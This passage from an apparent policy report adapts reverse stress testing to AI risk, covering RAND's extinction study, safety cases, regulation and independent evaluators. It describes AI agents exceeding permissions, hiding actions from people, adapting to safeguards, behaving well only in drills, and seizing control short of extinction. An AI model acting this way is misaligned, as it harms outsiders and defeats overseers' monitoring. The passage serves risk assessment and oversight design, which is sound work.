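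The data cover 2018 to 2024 and come from Comtrade, the United Nations' database of international trade. After cleaning, they contained 141,204 transactions between 125 countries. Smith and colleagues simplified wire production to four stages (ore, unrefined copper, refined copper and wire) and linked the countries that regularly traded with one another at each stage.

The search starts at the American border. If wire imports fall by an amount $L$, the model assigns supplier $i$ the share

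$$a_i = L\,\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(x_i, X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)}$$

where $x_i$ is the change in that supplier's shipments and $X$ is the change in all suppliers' shipments combined. The covariance is large if the supplier's shipments have fluctuated a lot and have tended to fall when the total fell. Suppose there are only two suppliers and they fluctuate independently, one with a standard deviation of 3,000 tonnes and the other with 1,000. Their variances have a ratio of nine to one, so the model attributes 9,000 tonnes of a 10,000-tonne shortfall to the more volatile supplier.

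The model then attributes Mexico's missing wire to missing refined copper, divides that loss among Mexico's own suppliers in the same way, and continues up the supply chain to the ore. Because the covariance estimates were uncertain, Smith and colleagues also repeated the calculation with 1,000 randomly altered versions of them.

For wire, Canada accounted for about 85,000 tonnes of the loss in the most likely route to a 50% fall, compared with 27,000 for Mexico, South Korea, Chile and Peru together. Canada's share of the five largest losses rose from 64% in the 5% scenario to 76% in the 50% scenario. Its share probably rose because small suppliers can't lose more than they sell, so a large shortfall has to come mainly from the biggest one. A search that starts from a small disruption can therefore be misleading about what would cause a large one.

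The results for ore are much less reliable. For a 5% fall in wire imports, the main calculation ranked Turkey, Spain and Brazil highest. The top five in the version with random variations were Canada, the United States, Australia, Taiwan and Papua New Guinea, and only the United States was in the top five both times. This is probably because the model divides the seven years into just five periods, which leaves only four changes per supplier for estimating how all the suppliers vary together. The supply chain also can't be traced back beyond Canada, the largest source of wire, because the data showed no Canadian imports from the earlier stages.

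Even with these weaknesses, the search can produce an answer because the problem is well defined. The causes and the outcome are both measured in tonnes, so the total harm is the sum of the losses. The list of suppliers is finite, and past trade gives some idea of how they behave. Copper mine operators also don't study the test and change their plans in response.

The search can still miss causes that do not appear in past shipment data. In July 2025 the United States announced a 50% tariff on imported copper products, including wire. A search using a model built on trade up to 2024 would not have identified the American government as a possible cause of a fall in American imports.

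### Working backward from human extinction

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a study that started from the most extreme harm outside the firm, human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it.

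The team counted only human extinction as the endpoint. A collapse of society did not qualify, nor did a disease that killed 99.99% of people, because more than 800,000 would survive and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The team asked only whether an AI could cause extinction, leaving aside whether it would want to.

The researchers considered nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They concluded that a nuclear war, however terrible, would probably leave survivors. They could not rule out extinction through engineered pandemics or deliberate, extreme warming, but thought that both would be immensely hard to cause and that neither could happen by accident.

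Working backward, they also identified four conditions that an AI would have to meet. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating after the people who maintained it were gone. If any were missing, the attempt would fail. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that meets all four, perhaps without intending to.

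A list of necessary conditions is useful even without a probability for each scenario. Since extinction requires all four, it can't be more probable than the least probable of them:

$$P(\text{extinction}) \leq \min(P_1, P_2, P_3, P_4)$$

If the chance that an AI could keep running without people were 2%, the risk of extinction would be at most 2%, however likely the other conditions were. Multiplying the four probabilities together would be a mistake because the conditions are not independent. An AI capable enough to meet one might well meet the others. If each had a 20% chance, multiplication would give 0.16%, but the risk could be close to 20%.

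The bound is valid only if the conditions are necessary. The first condition looks doubtful, because people have driven many species to extinction without having that as an objective. An AI that wanted land or energy for another purpose might do the same to us.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to reduce such risks, raised different objections in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It asked why a very advanced AI would limit itself to the three threats RAND had examined. It also argued that conquerors rarely kill everyone. In 1940 the Netherlands surrendered to Germany after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the population. An AI that took control in a similar way would then have as long as it liked to decide what happened to the survivors.

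The Dutch example understates the force a conqueror needs, because the German army had already invaded and was threatening to bomb other cities. But the general point is right. People could lose control long before anyone could kill them all, so we can't infer much about the risk of losing control from evidence that extinction is difficult. A commenter on the article replied that RAND had deliberately chosen a narrow scope and that critics should offer a concrete counterexample. That is a fair defence of the study as an answer to its own question, but a developer would still do better to start from the loss of control, when people might have time to act.

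Vermeer recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting powerful greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance. These measures would help whether an AI, a government or a terrorist group caused the danger. He could recommend them without knowing how likely any scenario was.

### Where the calculation breaks down for AI

RAND could not calculate the most probable scenario, as Smith and colleagues did, so it had to reason about conditions instead. One obstacle is that nobody has a reliable model of the harm. A bank can estimate how many borrowers default when unemployment rises by two percentage points, but nobody can work out how many people die if an AI model becomes 10% better at biology. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that tests of a model's capabilities do not directly measure the risk it poses.

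The relative probabilities are missing too. Sparviero and Viola (2025), in *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios*, explain how a financial firm can get them from history. In one version of their method, a firm that wants to know what usually accompanies a 3% daily fall in American shares collects all past days with roughly that fall and averages what bonds, currencies and other assets did. The average can mislead if those days followed two opposite patterns, as in Zhou and Nolde's currency portfolio. An AI developer can't use even this imperfect method, because it has no past catastrophes to average.

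It does have records of smaller incidents. Ziosi and colleagues warn that many incident databases depend on voluntary reports, so they tend to contain the incidents that attracted public attention, which may not be the most likely or most severe. The copper results suggest that even a complete record of small incidents might not reveal what would cause a large one.

People who want to cause harm can also respond to precautions. Suppose there are three routes to a disaster, with 10%, 9% and 8% chances of success. If they are independent accidents, the chance that at least one happens is about 25%, and blocking the most likely route reduces it to about 16%. If they are options for an attacker who will try only the best one, blocking that route reduces the chance of success only from 10% to 9%, because the attacker switches to the next. A developer that treats attackers like accidents would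 greatly overestimate how much it had reduced the risk. An AI model that has learned about its developer's safeguards could adapt to them in the same way.

There are also many paths to the same outcome, and which one looks most plausible can depend on how the analyst groups them. Suppose the theft of a model has a 0.3% chance of leading to a catastrophe, while ten different kinds of misuse have a 0.1% chance each. Theft ranks first if the analyst lists each kind of misuse separately, but misuse ranks well above it, at about 1%, if the analyst groups them together. Both lists are correct, so a developer should look at both, and especially at conditions that many of the paths share.

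Engineers use fishbone diagrams to list the possible causes of one event. The event is the head of the fish, and the causes branch off the spine. Ziosi and colleagues cite Koessler and Schuett, who recommend the diagram for uncertain AI risks but consider it unsuitable for causes that interact in complicated ways. For example, one developer's early release can push a competitor to shorten its tests, which puts pressure back on the first developer. A fishbone diagram can't show that loop because it draws each cause as a separate bone.

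### Making expert judgement more reliable

When there is no history to learn from, "the most plausible scenario" means the one experts find most plausible, and experts disagree widely about AI. Vermeer mentions forecasts of between 0% and 10% for the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100, but his team doubted such numbers were useful for policy. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls the likelihood of extinction unacceptably high if AI development continues on its default course. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

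Experts may disagree partly because they count different outcomes, as Rees and Ord did, and a written endpoint removes that source of disagreement. It doesn't settle their other disagreements, and combining their answers can hide those. If one expert puts the probability at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 100,000, the ordinary average is about 1 in 200, while the geometric average is about 1 in 3,200. The developer should show its board both experts' answers and their reasons.

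A reverse stress test makes this somewhat easier, because the experts only have to rank the causes, as the FSA allowed British firms to do. Two experts who disagree a thousandfold about the overall risk may still agree that misuse is a more likely cause than theft.

The "dark speculation" proposal, which divides the work between storytellers and insurance underwriters, deals with events that nobody has listed yet. Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has thought of. In each round, the storytellers add one new catastrophe, which moves it from the third category to the second. The underwriters assess it and update their estimates for real events, and the organisers publish the story and the combined estimates.

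Carpenter and colleagues also calculate how much an analyst underestimates the expected loss by not doing this:

$$\text{missed loss} = (1-\pi)\,\lambda\,\xi$$

$\lambda$ is the yearly frequency of a catastrophe, $\xi$ is the average damage, and $\pi$ is the probability that the analyst would have thought of it anyway. A catastrophe with a yearly frequency of 0.1% and average damage of $2 trillion has an expected loss of $2 billion a year. An analyst with a 25% chance of thinking of it would, on average, miss $1.5 billion of that.

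In this calculation, Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the underwriters' damage estimates but assume that overestimates and underestimates cancel out. If all the underwriters relied on the same mistaken idea and overestimated the damage tenfold, further rounds would repeat the mistake. Fire insurance underwriters eventually find out how many houses burned down, but nobody can check an estimate for an AI catastrophe in the same way.

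Separating the two groups still seems worthwhile, because someone who has spent a week making a disaster sound convincing is in a poor position to judge how likely it is. The proposal also sensibly requires a good story to identify an earlier action, by a person or an AI system, that would have prevented the catastrophe. This makes the stories more useful to a developer because they show where the developer or somebody else could have stepped in.

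A developer could also ask the experts to predict smaller events that it can observe within a year, such as how often its agents will exceed their permissions in tests, and give more weight to the experts who predict well. Skill at forecasting small events may not carry over to catastrophes, but the results would at least show which experts are consistently overconfident.

The other check would show when to stop writing stories. While working as wartime codebreakers, Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a rule for estimating how often something new will turn up. If 40 stories contain 12 causes that appear only once, the chance that the next story contains a new cause is roughly 12 in 40, or 30%. A developer that got this result would know that its search was far from finished. A low figure would be weaker evidence that the search was finished, because the writers might just have run out of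 ideas. Ziosi and colleagues mention a similar danger with catalogues of AI risks, which can look complete when nobody has the data to tell.

### Safety cases

A safety case also starts from an unacceptable outcome, but it is an argument that the outcome won't happen. Operators of nuclear plants and aircraft have long written such cases for regulators, and in 2024 Clymer and colleagues adapted the method to advanced AI in *Safety Cases*. A developer defines the system and how people will use it, then specifies the outcomes the developer must prevent. It justifies its assumptions about the setting, divides the system into parts, and assesses the risk from each part and from their interactions.

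Clymer and colleagues described four kinds of argument a developer might use: that the AI cannot cause the outcome, that outside controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy enough not to try, and that a credible AI adviser judges it to be safe. After agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a developer could hardly argue that the best agents cannot attack other companies. It would have to rely more on the other three arguments, which are harder to verify.

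Reverse stress tests work well with safety cases. The test team assumes that an outcome ruled out in the safety case has happened, so at least one claim in the case must be false. The team can then go through the claims and ask how each could have failed without anyone noticing. People writing a safety case can stop once the argument looks convincing, so it helps to have a team that succeeds by finding a flaw in it.

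### Starting from $1 billion of damage by AI agents

None of the company frameworks described earlier contains a worked search of this kind. Even Meta's threat scenarios do not show which safeguards would all have to fail at once. The following example is therefore invented and deliberately general.

A developer runs thousands of AI agents, some for its own research and some for customers. It assumes that the agents have done at least $1 billion of damage to third parties within 30 days by doing things that neither the developer nor a customer had permitted. The total includes repairs, lost income and stolen money across all connected incidents. It excludes the developer's own losses and any fall in its share price. It also excludes attacks that a customer ordered, which would need a separate search.

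The harm is easier to estimate here than for a pandemic, because people have experience with expensive computer failures. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct cost to the largest American companies at $5.4 billion. A widespread software failure can therefore cause well over $1 billion in losses, even without an AI agent or any intent to harm.

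The same $1 billion total could come from one victim losing all of it, 100 losing $10 million each, or 10,000 losing $100,000 each. A single loss that large would probably require access to something critical, such as a payment system. Ten thousand small losses would be more likely if the victims all used the same software. The team should search for each of these cases separately, because keeping agents away from payment systems would do little to protect 10,000 small businesses.

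In all these versions, several conditions must have held:

| What must have been true | What must have failed | Early sign |
|---|---|---|
| The agents went beyond their task | Training and tests meant to keep them within scope | Agents take small unauthorised shortcuts in tests |
| They could reach other organisations' systems | Isolation and limits on their permissions | Agents repeatedly try to make blocked connections |
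| Nobody recognised the problem in time | Monitoring of the agents' actions | Monitors miss misbehaviour that staff planted as a drill |
| Nobody stopped the agents in time | The shutdown procedure | Shutdown drills take longer as more customers depend on the agents |
| The victims could not quickly undo the damage | The victims' own security and backups | Many potential victims rely on the same supplier |

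The first four safeguards belong mainly to the developer. If each has a 10% chance of failing and they fail independently, all four fail in one case out of 10,000. If there is also a 1% chance that a single mistake disables all of them, the chance that all four fail rises to about 1 in 100. For example, staff might believe that a group of agents is working in a sealed test environment when it is connected to the internet, and so switch off the usual monitoring and ignore the alarms. The team should spend much of its time looking for such mistakes, because they affect the risk here far more than a modest improvement in any one safeguard would.

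The 10% figure is a guess. Ziosi and colleagues note that many safeguards for frontier AI are too new to have a record of working in real conditions. Drills can supply some failure rates, but as noted earlier, models may behave well only in drills.

The time the developer has to stop the agents depends on how the damage grows. Suppose it reaches $1 billion after ten hours. If it grows steadily by $100 million an hour, stopping the agents after five hours limits the damage to $500 million. If it starts at $1 million and doubles every hour, stopping them after five hours limits it to $32 million. But delay is worse when the damage doubles, since stopping after 12 hours would mean about $4 billion of damage, compared with $1.2 billion under steady growth. Waiting for executives to approve a shutdown, as in the earlier example of the stolen model, would therefore be especially damaging if the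 agents spread quickly.

Next, a panel of experts would rank the possible causes. They could start from the Hugging Face intrusion and ask what would have turned it into a $1 billion event. The agents might have attacked hundreds of companies instead of one, or destroyed data that many other developers needed. This grounds the discussion in a real incident, but the panel should also write some scenarios that don't resemble it. Otherwise, the panel will only prepare for a larger version of the same incident.

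Some early warning signs may not depend on a particular scenario. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from mathematical models of populations and ecosystems. They could be valuable for large groups of interacting agents, which may be dangerous together even if each agent looks harmless. But until the indicators have correctly predicted real AI incidents, a developer would be unwise to rely on them in place of drills.

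Finally, the team changes a safeguard and repeats the search. If the developer prevents agents in test environments from connecting to the internet, the mistaken belief that a test is sealed no longer leads to $1 billion of damage. The most plausible remaining route might begin with agents that work for customers and need internet access to do their jobs. Blocking that access would make them useless, so the developer would have to decide how much of their usefulness to give up to protect people who had never bought its product.

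## Who should set the endpoint and act on the result

A reverse stress test can show a developer how its product could harm outsiders, but it can't make the developer withdraw the product. Suppose a test with a good external endpoint finds scenario B from the earlier example, the wave of cyberattacks. The scenario has a 0.2% chance of happening each year, and it would do $2 trillion of harm to outsiders and cost the developer $50 billion. The attackers would rely on an AI agent that the developer sells for security research, which earns it $1 billion a year. Withdrawing the agent would spare outsiders an expected $4 billion a year. The developer would avoid only $100 million a year in expected losses and give up the $1 billion in earnings, so it would be $900 million a year worse off.

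British banks have to act after a reverse stress test if the risk of their own failure exceeds their risk appetite. This rule wouldn't stop the developer in scenario B from selling the agent, because the developer survives. If the attacks brought in more money than they cost, the developer would have even less reason to stop.

Running the test could also weaken the developer's position in court. After an attack, the victims' lawyers would ask for the document showing that the board knew about the danger and accepted it. That prospect gives the board a reason to fix the problem, but it would be cheaper to skip the test, or to commission it through lawyers in the hope that legal privilege keeps the result secret.

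Developers sometimes give up money for safety, as OpenAI did when it paused part of its training after the Hugging Face intrusion. But outsiders can't count on the firm to take a precaution that costs it $900 million a year when nobody requires it to.

### What directors may do and what they must do

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts give directors wide discretion. A board that withdrew the agent could argue that a reputation for safety is worth more in the long run than $1 billion a year, and a court would be unlikely to second-guess it. Directors can therefore remove the danger, but they generally don't have to.

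Directors do have to watch for harm to people outside the firm. In 2015 listeria in Blue Bell's ice cream killed three people, and in 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder's lawsuit against the directors go ahead because the board appeared to have no system for monitoring food safety. An AI developer's board probably needs such a system for catastrophic risks. But directors owe this duty to the company and its shareholders, and a board that carefully monitors a danger and then accepts it has usually met that duty.

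Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company materially affects, so they can take the $4 billion of expected harm into account. The law doesn't specify how much weight to give it. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, so the victims of a cyberattack can't. In a listed company, shareholders who sue must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

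OpenAI's charter is stricter. Under conditions that Delaware's attorney general obtained in 2025, its directors may consider only the company's mission when deciding questions of safety and security. Read literally, this bars them from weighing the $1 billion. However, the mission is to make advanced AI benefit humanity, and directors who wanted to keep the agent could argue that its benefits outweigh the danger.

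A binding limit would change the decision more than any of this, because Delaware's courts do not let directors knowingly break the law, even at a profit. Suppose a statute prohibited developers from leaving open any known route to $1 trillion of outside harm if its probability was above 0.1% a year. Scenario B, at an estimated 0.2%, would exceed the limit, and the agent's earnings would no longer matter. The developer would still have a reason to lower its estimate to 0.09%, so somebody else would have to check it.

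Safety engineers already use rules that don't depend on how much loss the firm can withstand. Ziosi and colleagues describe two ways to decide how much risk to accept. An organisation can ask how much risk it can take without endangering its own stability or long-term goals, which is close to the banks' risk appetite. Or it can reduce risks to people until they are "as low as reasonably practicable". The British nuclear industry combines this second principle with fixed limits. A risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those limits, operators must keep making improvements unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

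Under such a rule, the developer would have to withdraw the agent or find a cheaper way to make it safe, since a cost of $1 billion is not disproportionate to $4 billion of harm. This comparison is only as reliable as the estimate of harm, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to uncertain, safety-critical decisions. A fixed upper limit is therefore also worth having.

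### Four ways to divide the work

Somebody has to choose the endpoint, find the scenarios and make sure the developer acts on them. These jobs need not all go to the same organisation.

| | Information | Independence | Authority | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The developer does everything** | Excellent on its own models, weak on the world outside | Very low | Can change the model immediately, but nobody can force it to | Easy |
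| **A regulator fixes the endpoint and developers search** | Nearly as good, if developers report honestly | High for the endpoint, low for the scenarios | Strong if the regulator can reject a test and order changes | Manageable |
| **A public body tests several developers together** | Best on effects that developers cause jointly | High | Often none over individual participants | Difficult, because rivals' secrets end up in one place |
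| **Exposed institutions test themselves** | Best on the harm, weak on the models | High | Can improve only their own defences | Easy, unless they need the developer's secrets |

Developers now do almost everything themselves. If a regulator set the endpoint, as the ECB did for its 110 banks, developers could no longer choose an outcome they would never have to worry about. They could still do a poor job of searching for ways to reach that endpoint, but the regulator could compare their answers. If four developers found that a stolen model could lead to $1 trillion of harm and a fifth didn't mention theft, the regulator would know to ask the fifth about it.

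Comparing the firms' separate answers is not enough when the danger comes from what they do together. Financial authorities have recently begun to test for this kind of danger.

### What a joint test finds

In June 2023 the Bank of England launched an exercise with about 50 banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and other firms. Participants had to imagine a sudden global market shock lasting ten business days and report what they would do. The Bank of England (2024) then compared their answers, worked out how their actions would affect markets and gave them worse conditions in another round.

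Many firms' plans depended on help that nobody intended to give. More than half of the fund managers thought they could meet some urgent needs with more repo, which is a short-term loan secured on bonds. But when the Bank asked the lenders, it found that over a third of these managers had at least one fund to which none of the participating banks would have lent more. Testers who looked at the fund and the bank separately might have accepted the loan as a rescue measure for the fund while also approving of the bank's caution in refusing it.

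In the exercise, participants wanted to sell about £7.5 billion of sterling corporate bonds. The banks that normally buy from them were willing to hold about £4 billion, and other buyers were slow to arrive. The Bank concluded that prices would have to fall rapidly before the market could clear. The sellers were reacting to their own losses or following their usual risk rules, and together they made the shock worse.

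Some fears were exaggerated. Clearing houses stand between the two sides of a trade and demand collateral from both. Their members' median estimate of the extra collateral they would have to provide was nine times the clearing houses' own. A firm that overestimates such a demand may sell assets unnecessarily.

In France, the central bank, the ACPR (which supervises banks and insurers) and the AMF (which regulates markets) began a similar exercise in October 2025. It uses a 1-in-1,000 market shock over ten business days, and participants aren't told the cause. According to Banque de France, ACPR and AMF's *System-wide stress test (SWST) pilot exercise* (2026), the exercise is meant to identify chains of effects that single-sector tests don't capture. The second round began in June 2026. In it, participants face limits based on how much they all tried to sell in the first round, according to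 ACPR's *Why conduct an exercise covering the entire financial system?* The authorities expected to publish the final results by the end of 2026.

AI developers' emergency plans could fail in the same way as the funds'. Suppose five developers each plan to call in 25 specialists from the same 40-person security company if their agents get out of control. Each plan works if only one developer needs help. If a flaw in widely used software affects all five at once, they need 125 specialists and most of the plans fail. All five plans would pass if each developer were tested separately.

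Both exercises ran forward from a shock. A joint reverse stress test would start from the outcome, as in the earlier example of public services that depend on five developers. *System-wide stress testing* (2026), a report to the G7 countries by staff at the Banque de France and the Bank of England, relays the view that joint tests would suit AI risks. It also calls reverse stress testing particularly powerful for finding dangers nobody knows about yet, but it does not propose combining the two.

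A joint test can cover slow events as well as sudden ones. The Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) uses a five-year global recession. A similarly slow scenario would suit harms that build up gradually, such as growing dependence on AI.

In the French exercise, the authorities will neither publish individual results nor use them to justify supervisory action. The central banks' report recommends such assurances because firms answer better when they know how the authorities will use the information, but it also says that firms may check their answers less carefully when an exercise isn't binding. For AI developers, candour seems more important than precision, since the numbers would be rough anyway. But an authority that has promised not to act against individual participants needs another way to get the danger removed.

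The Bank of England has used its findings to argue for new market-wide rules, such as changes to how traders settle repo loans on government bonds. A public body could do the same for AI by running a confidential joint test and using the results to set an endpoint, which a regulator would then enforce on each developer separately. The public body would have to repeat the test often, because AI models change at least as fast as the market the Bank studied. Within about a year of the starting date of the Bank's test, hedge funds had gone from lending in the repo market to borrowing heavily. The Bank estimated that this change could more than double sales of government bonds in a similar shock.

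### Banks that prepare for AI-enabled attacks

A bank can test itself without waiting for a developer or a regulator. It could assume that it has exceeded its impact tolerance for payments and work backward through its own software, suppliers and staff, which it knows better than any AI developer. The ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) has three invented scenarios that the test could use, ranging from a local incident to disruption of the whole financial system. The ESRB also warns that AI could shorten the time banks have to repair a newly discovered weakness from weeks to hours.

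The bank has trouble finding out what the attacker can do. Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to their models with the strongest cyber skills. The ESRB reports that some European institutions got access late, that institutions in other EU countries got none, and that Anthropic then withdrew access, citing American export controls. A bank without access may prepare for an attacker with last year's capabilities. In a British government test that simulates an attack on a company network, models from late 2025 completed 34% of the steps on average, and a few months later the newest models completed all of them.

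Even a bank with full access can only repair its own defences. The ESRB believes that no fully effective framework for reducing the risk exists, and that one would require AI developers, software companies, banks and public authorities to take part. Many of the people at risk have no institution to run a test for them. A hospital can prepare for a pandemic, for example, but most of the people who would die in one will never take part in a stress test.

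These tests are still useful to the other three arrangements, because exposed institutions can estimate the harm much better than a developer can. For example, a regulator that wants to know when an attack on payments becomes a catastrophe should ask the banks.

### Who examines AI developers now

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. By mid-October Anthropic had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out criteria for evaluators, who should understand how tests of frontier models can go wrong and own no shares in the company they examine.

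Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, but the company can remove customer data, some details of its models and legally privileged information. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR can publicly object to a removal without revealing the content. The exception for privileged information might cover a reverse stress test that a developer had commissioned through its lawyers.

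Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom supervisors station in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replies that banks get whole teams backed by decades of practice, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". More staff would help, but bank examiners also work for an authority that can order the bank to change. METR can say publicly that Anthropic has left a route to catastrophe open, but it cannot make Anthropic close it.

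OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the access falls short of what Altman promised. METR is one of the four, so it will examine two of the leading developers. It may be able to notice when both rely on the same emergency plan, if its agreements let it combine what it learns from each.

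The six companies that signed the White House accord in September, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, promised four layers of control. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the one-page document calls for technical controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the other three. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

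According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have their board committees meet by then. These committees would be well placed to adopt an external endpoint, since they will see the auditors' findings and oversee repairs. But the accord doesn't call for one, and a company that adopted one could later drop it.

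If a developer advertised an external endpoint and secretly ignored it, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, could perhaps treat this as deception. Baker Botts reports that the FTC is investigating several AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive conduct. The threat of enforcement would give a voluntary promise some force, although developers might respond by promising less.

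State laws add some outside scrutiny. Illinois will require independent audits of large developers from 2028, and New York is setting up an oversight office inside the department that regulates its banks and insurers. That department understands stress tests, so it would be a sensible place for one. But these laws do not make any level of risk unlawful.

The European Commission comes closest to having the power to impose an endpoint. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require a developer to reduce a systemic risk and, if necessary, take the model off the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers that follow the Code of Practice write their own criteria for acceptable risk. The Commission could reject criteria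 that were too lax, and after a few rejections developers would know roughly where the limit was. It probably couldn't set a single number for all developers unless EU legislators gave it that power.

### Why a firm might keep its own endpoint

A practical argument for keeping the test centred on the firm is that directors pay attention when the company's survival is at stake. A document about harm to society could end up with the public relations department. John Strand, who owns the security company Black Hills, welcomed METR's access to Anthropic partly because he considers AI models going rogue "an actual business risk". A safety team seeking money from a sceptical board might well get further with that argument than by appealing to the welfare of people outside the firm.

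But directors also respond to legal duties. British banks paid for protected backups and standby data centres after regulators made them set tolerances for harm to customers. A firm-centred test also draws directors' attention mainly to more likely threats, such as a funding crisis. Strand's argument gives the board reason to worry about a rogue model only if the model would ruin the company.

Another argument is that a firm can measure its own exposure but can only guess at harm to the rest of the world. This is a real advantage for a bank with good loan records. It is a smaller one for an AI developer, which would also have to guess at its own losses from a catastrophe. Those losses would depend on whether customers left, what courts awarded and whether the government closed or rescued the company. For a large cyberattack, the harm to outsiders may even be easier to estimate than the effect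 on the developer's share price, since insurers have studied what earlier computer failures cost.

### Running both tests

A developer could search twice, once starting from its own failure and once from an external endpoint, and calculate both its own loss and the outside harm for every scenario it finds. Scenarios that only the second search finds, like the cyberattacks in the earlier example, deserve the closest outside attention because the developer has little financial reason to prevent them. An evaluator would therefore need to see the full results of both searches.

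Running the tests together can also reveal links between them. Suppose a funding crisis has a probability of 2% a year, and a developer short of cash would cut its safety staff and release models early. If this raised the yearly probability of the pandemic from 0.01% to 0.1%, the overall probability would be

$$0.98 \times 0.01\% + 0.02 \times 0.1\% \approx 0.012\%$$

or about 18% more than without the crisis. Money set aside to keep the safety team running would then protect outsiders as well as the firm. Neither test would be likely to show this by itself, since one stops when the developer fails and the other may assume that the developer is working normally.

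The board should not merge the results into a single score, because a scenario's profits could then offset its harm to others, which is the problem the external endpoint was supposed to solve. The board can apply its own risk appetite to scenarios on the firm's list. Scenarios on the external list need a fixed limit and a duty to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, regardless of how those scenarios would affect profits.

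Directors might spend the whole meeting on the firm's list and approve the other list in the last five minutes. A separate committee with its own staff would make this less likely. It would cost more, but many of the scenarios and much of the analysis would serve both tests.

The developer can set the endpoint for its own failure, since its owners bear most of that loss. A public authority should set the endpoint for harm outside the firm after consulting the people and institutions at risk, and it should be able to order changes when a developer exceeds the limit. Until a legislature creates such an authority, a developer could have its new board committee publish an external endpoint and ask METR to report whether the company had respected it. The committee could still abandon the endpoint when keeping to it became expensive, but it would have to do so publicly.
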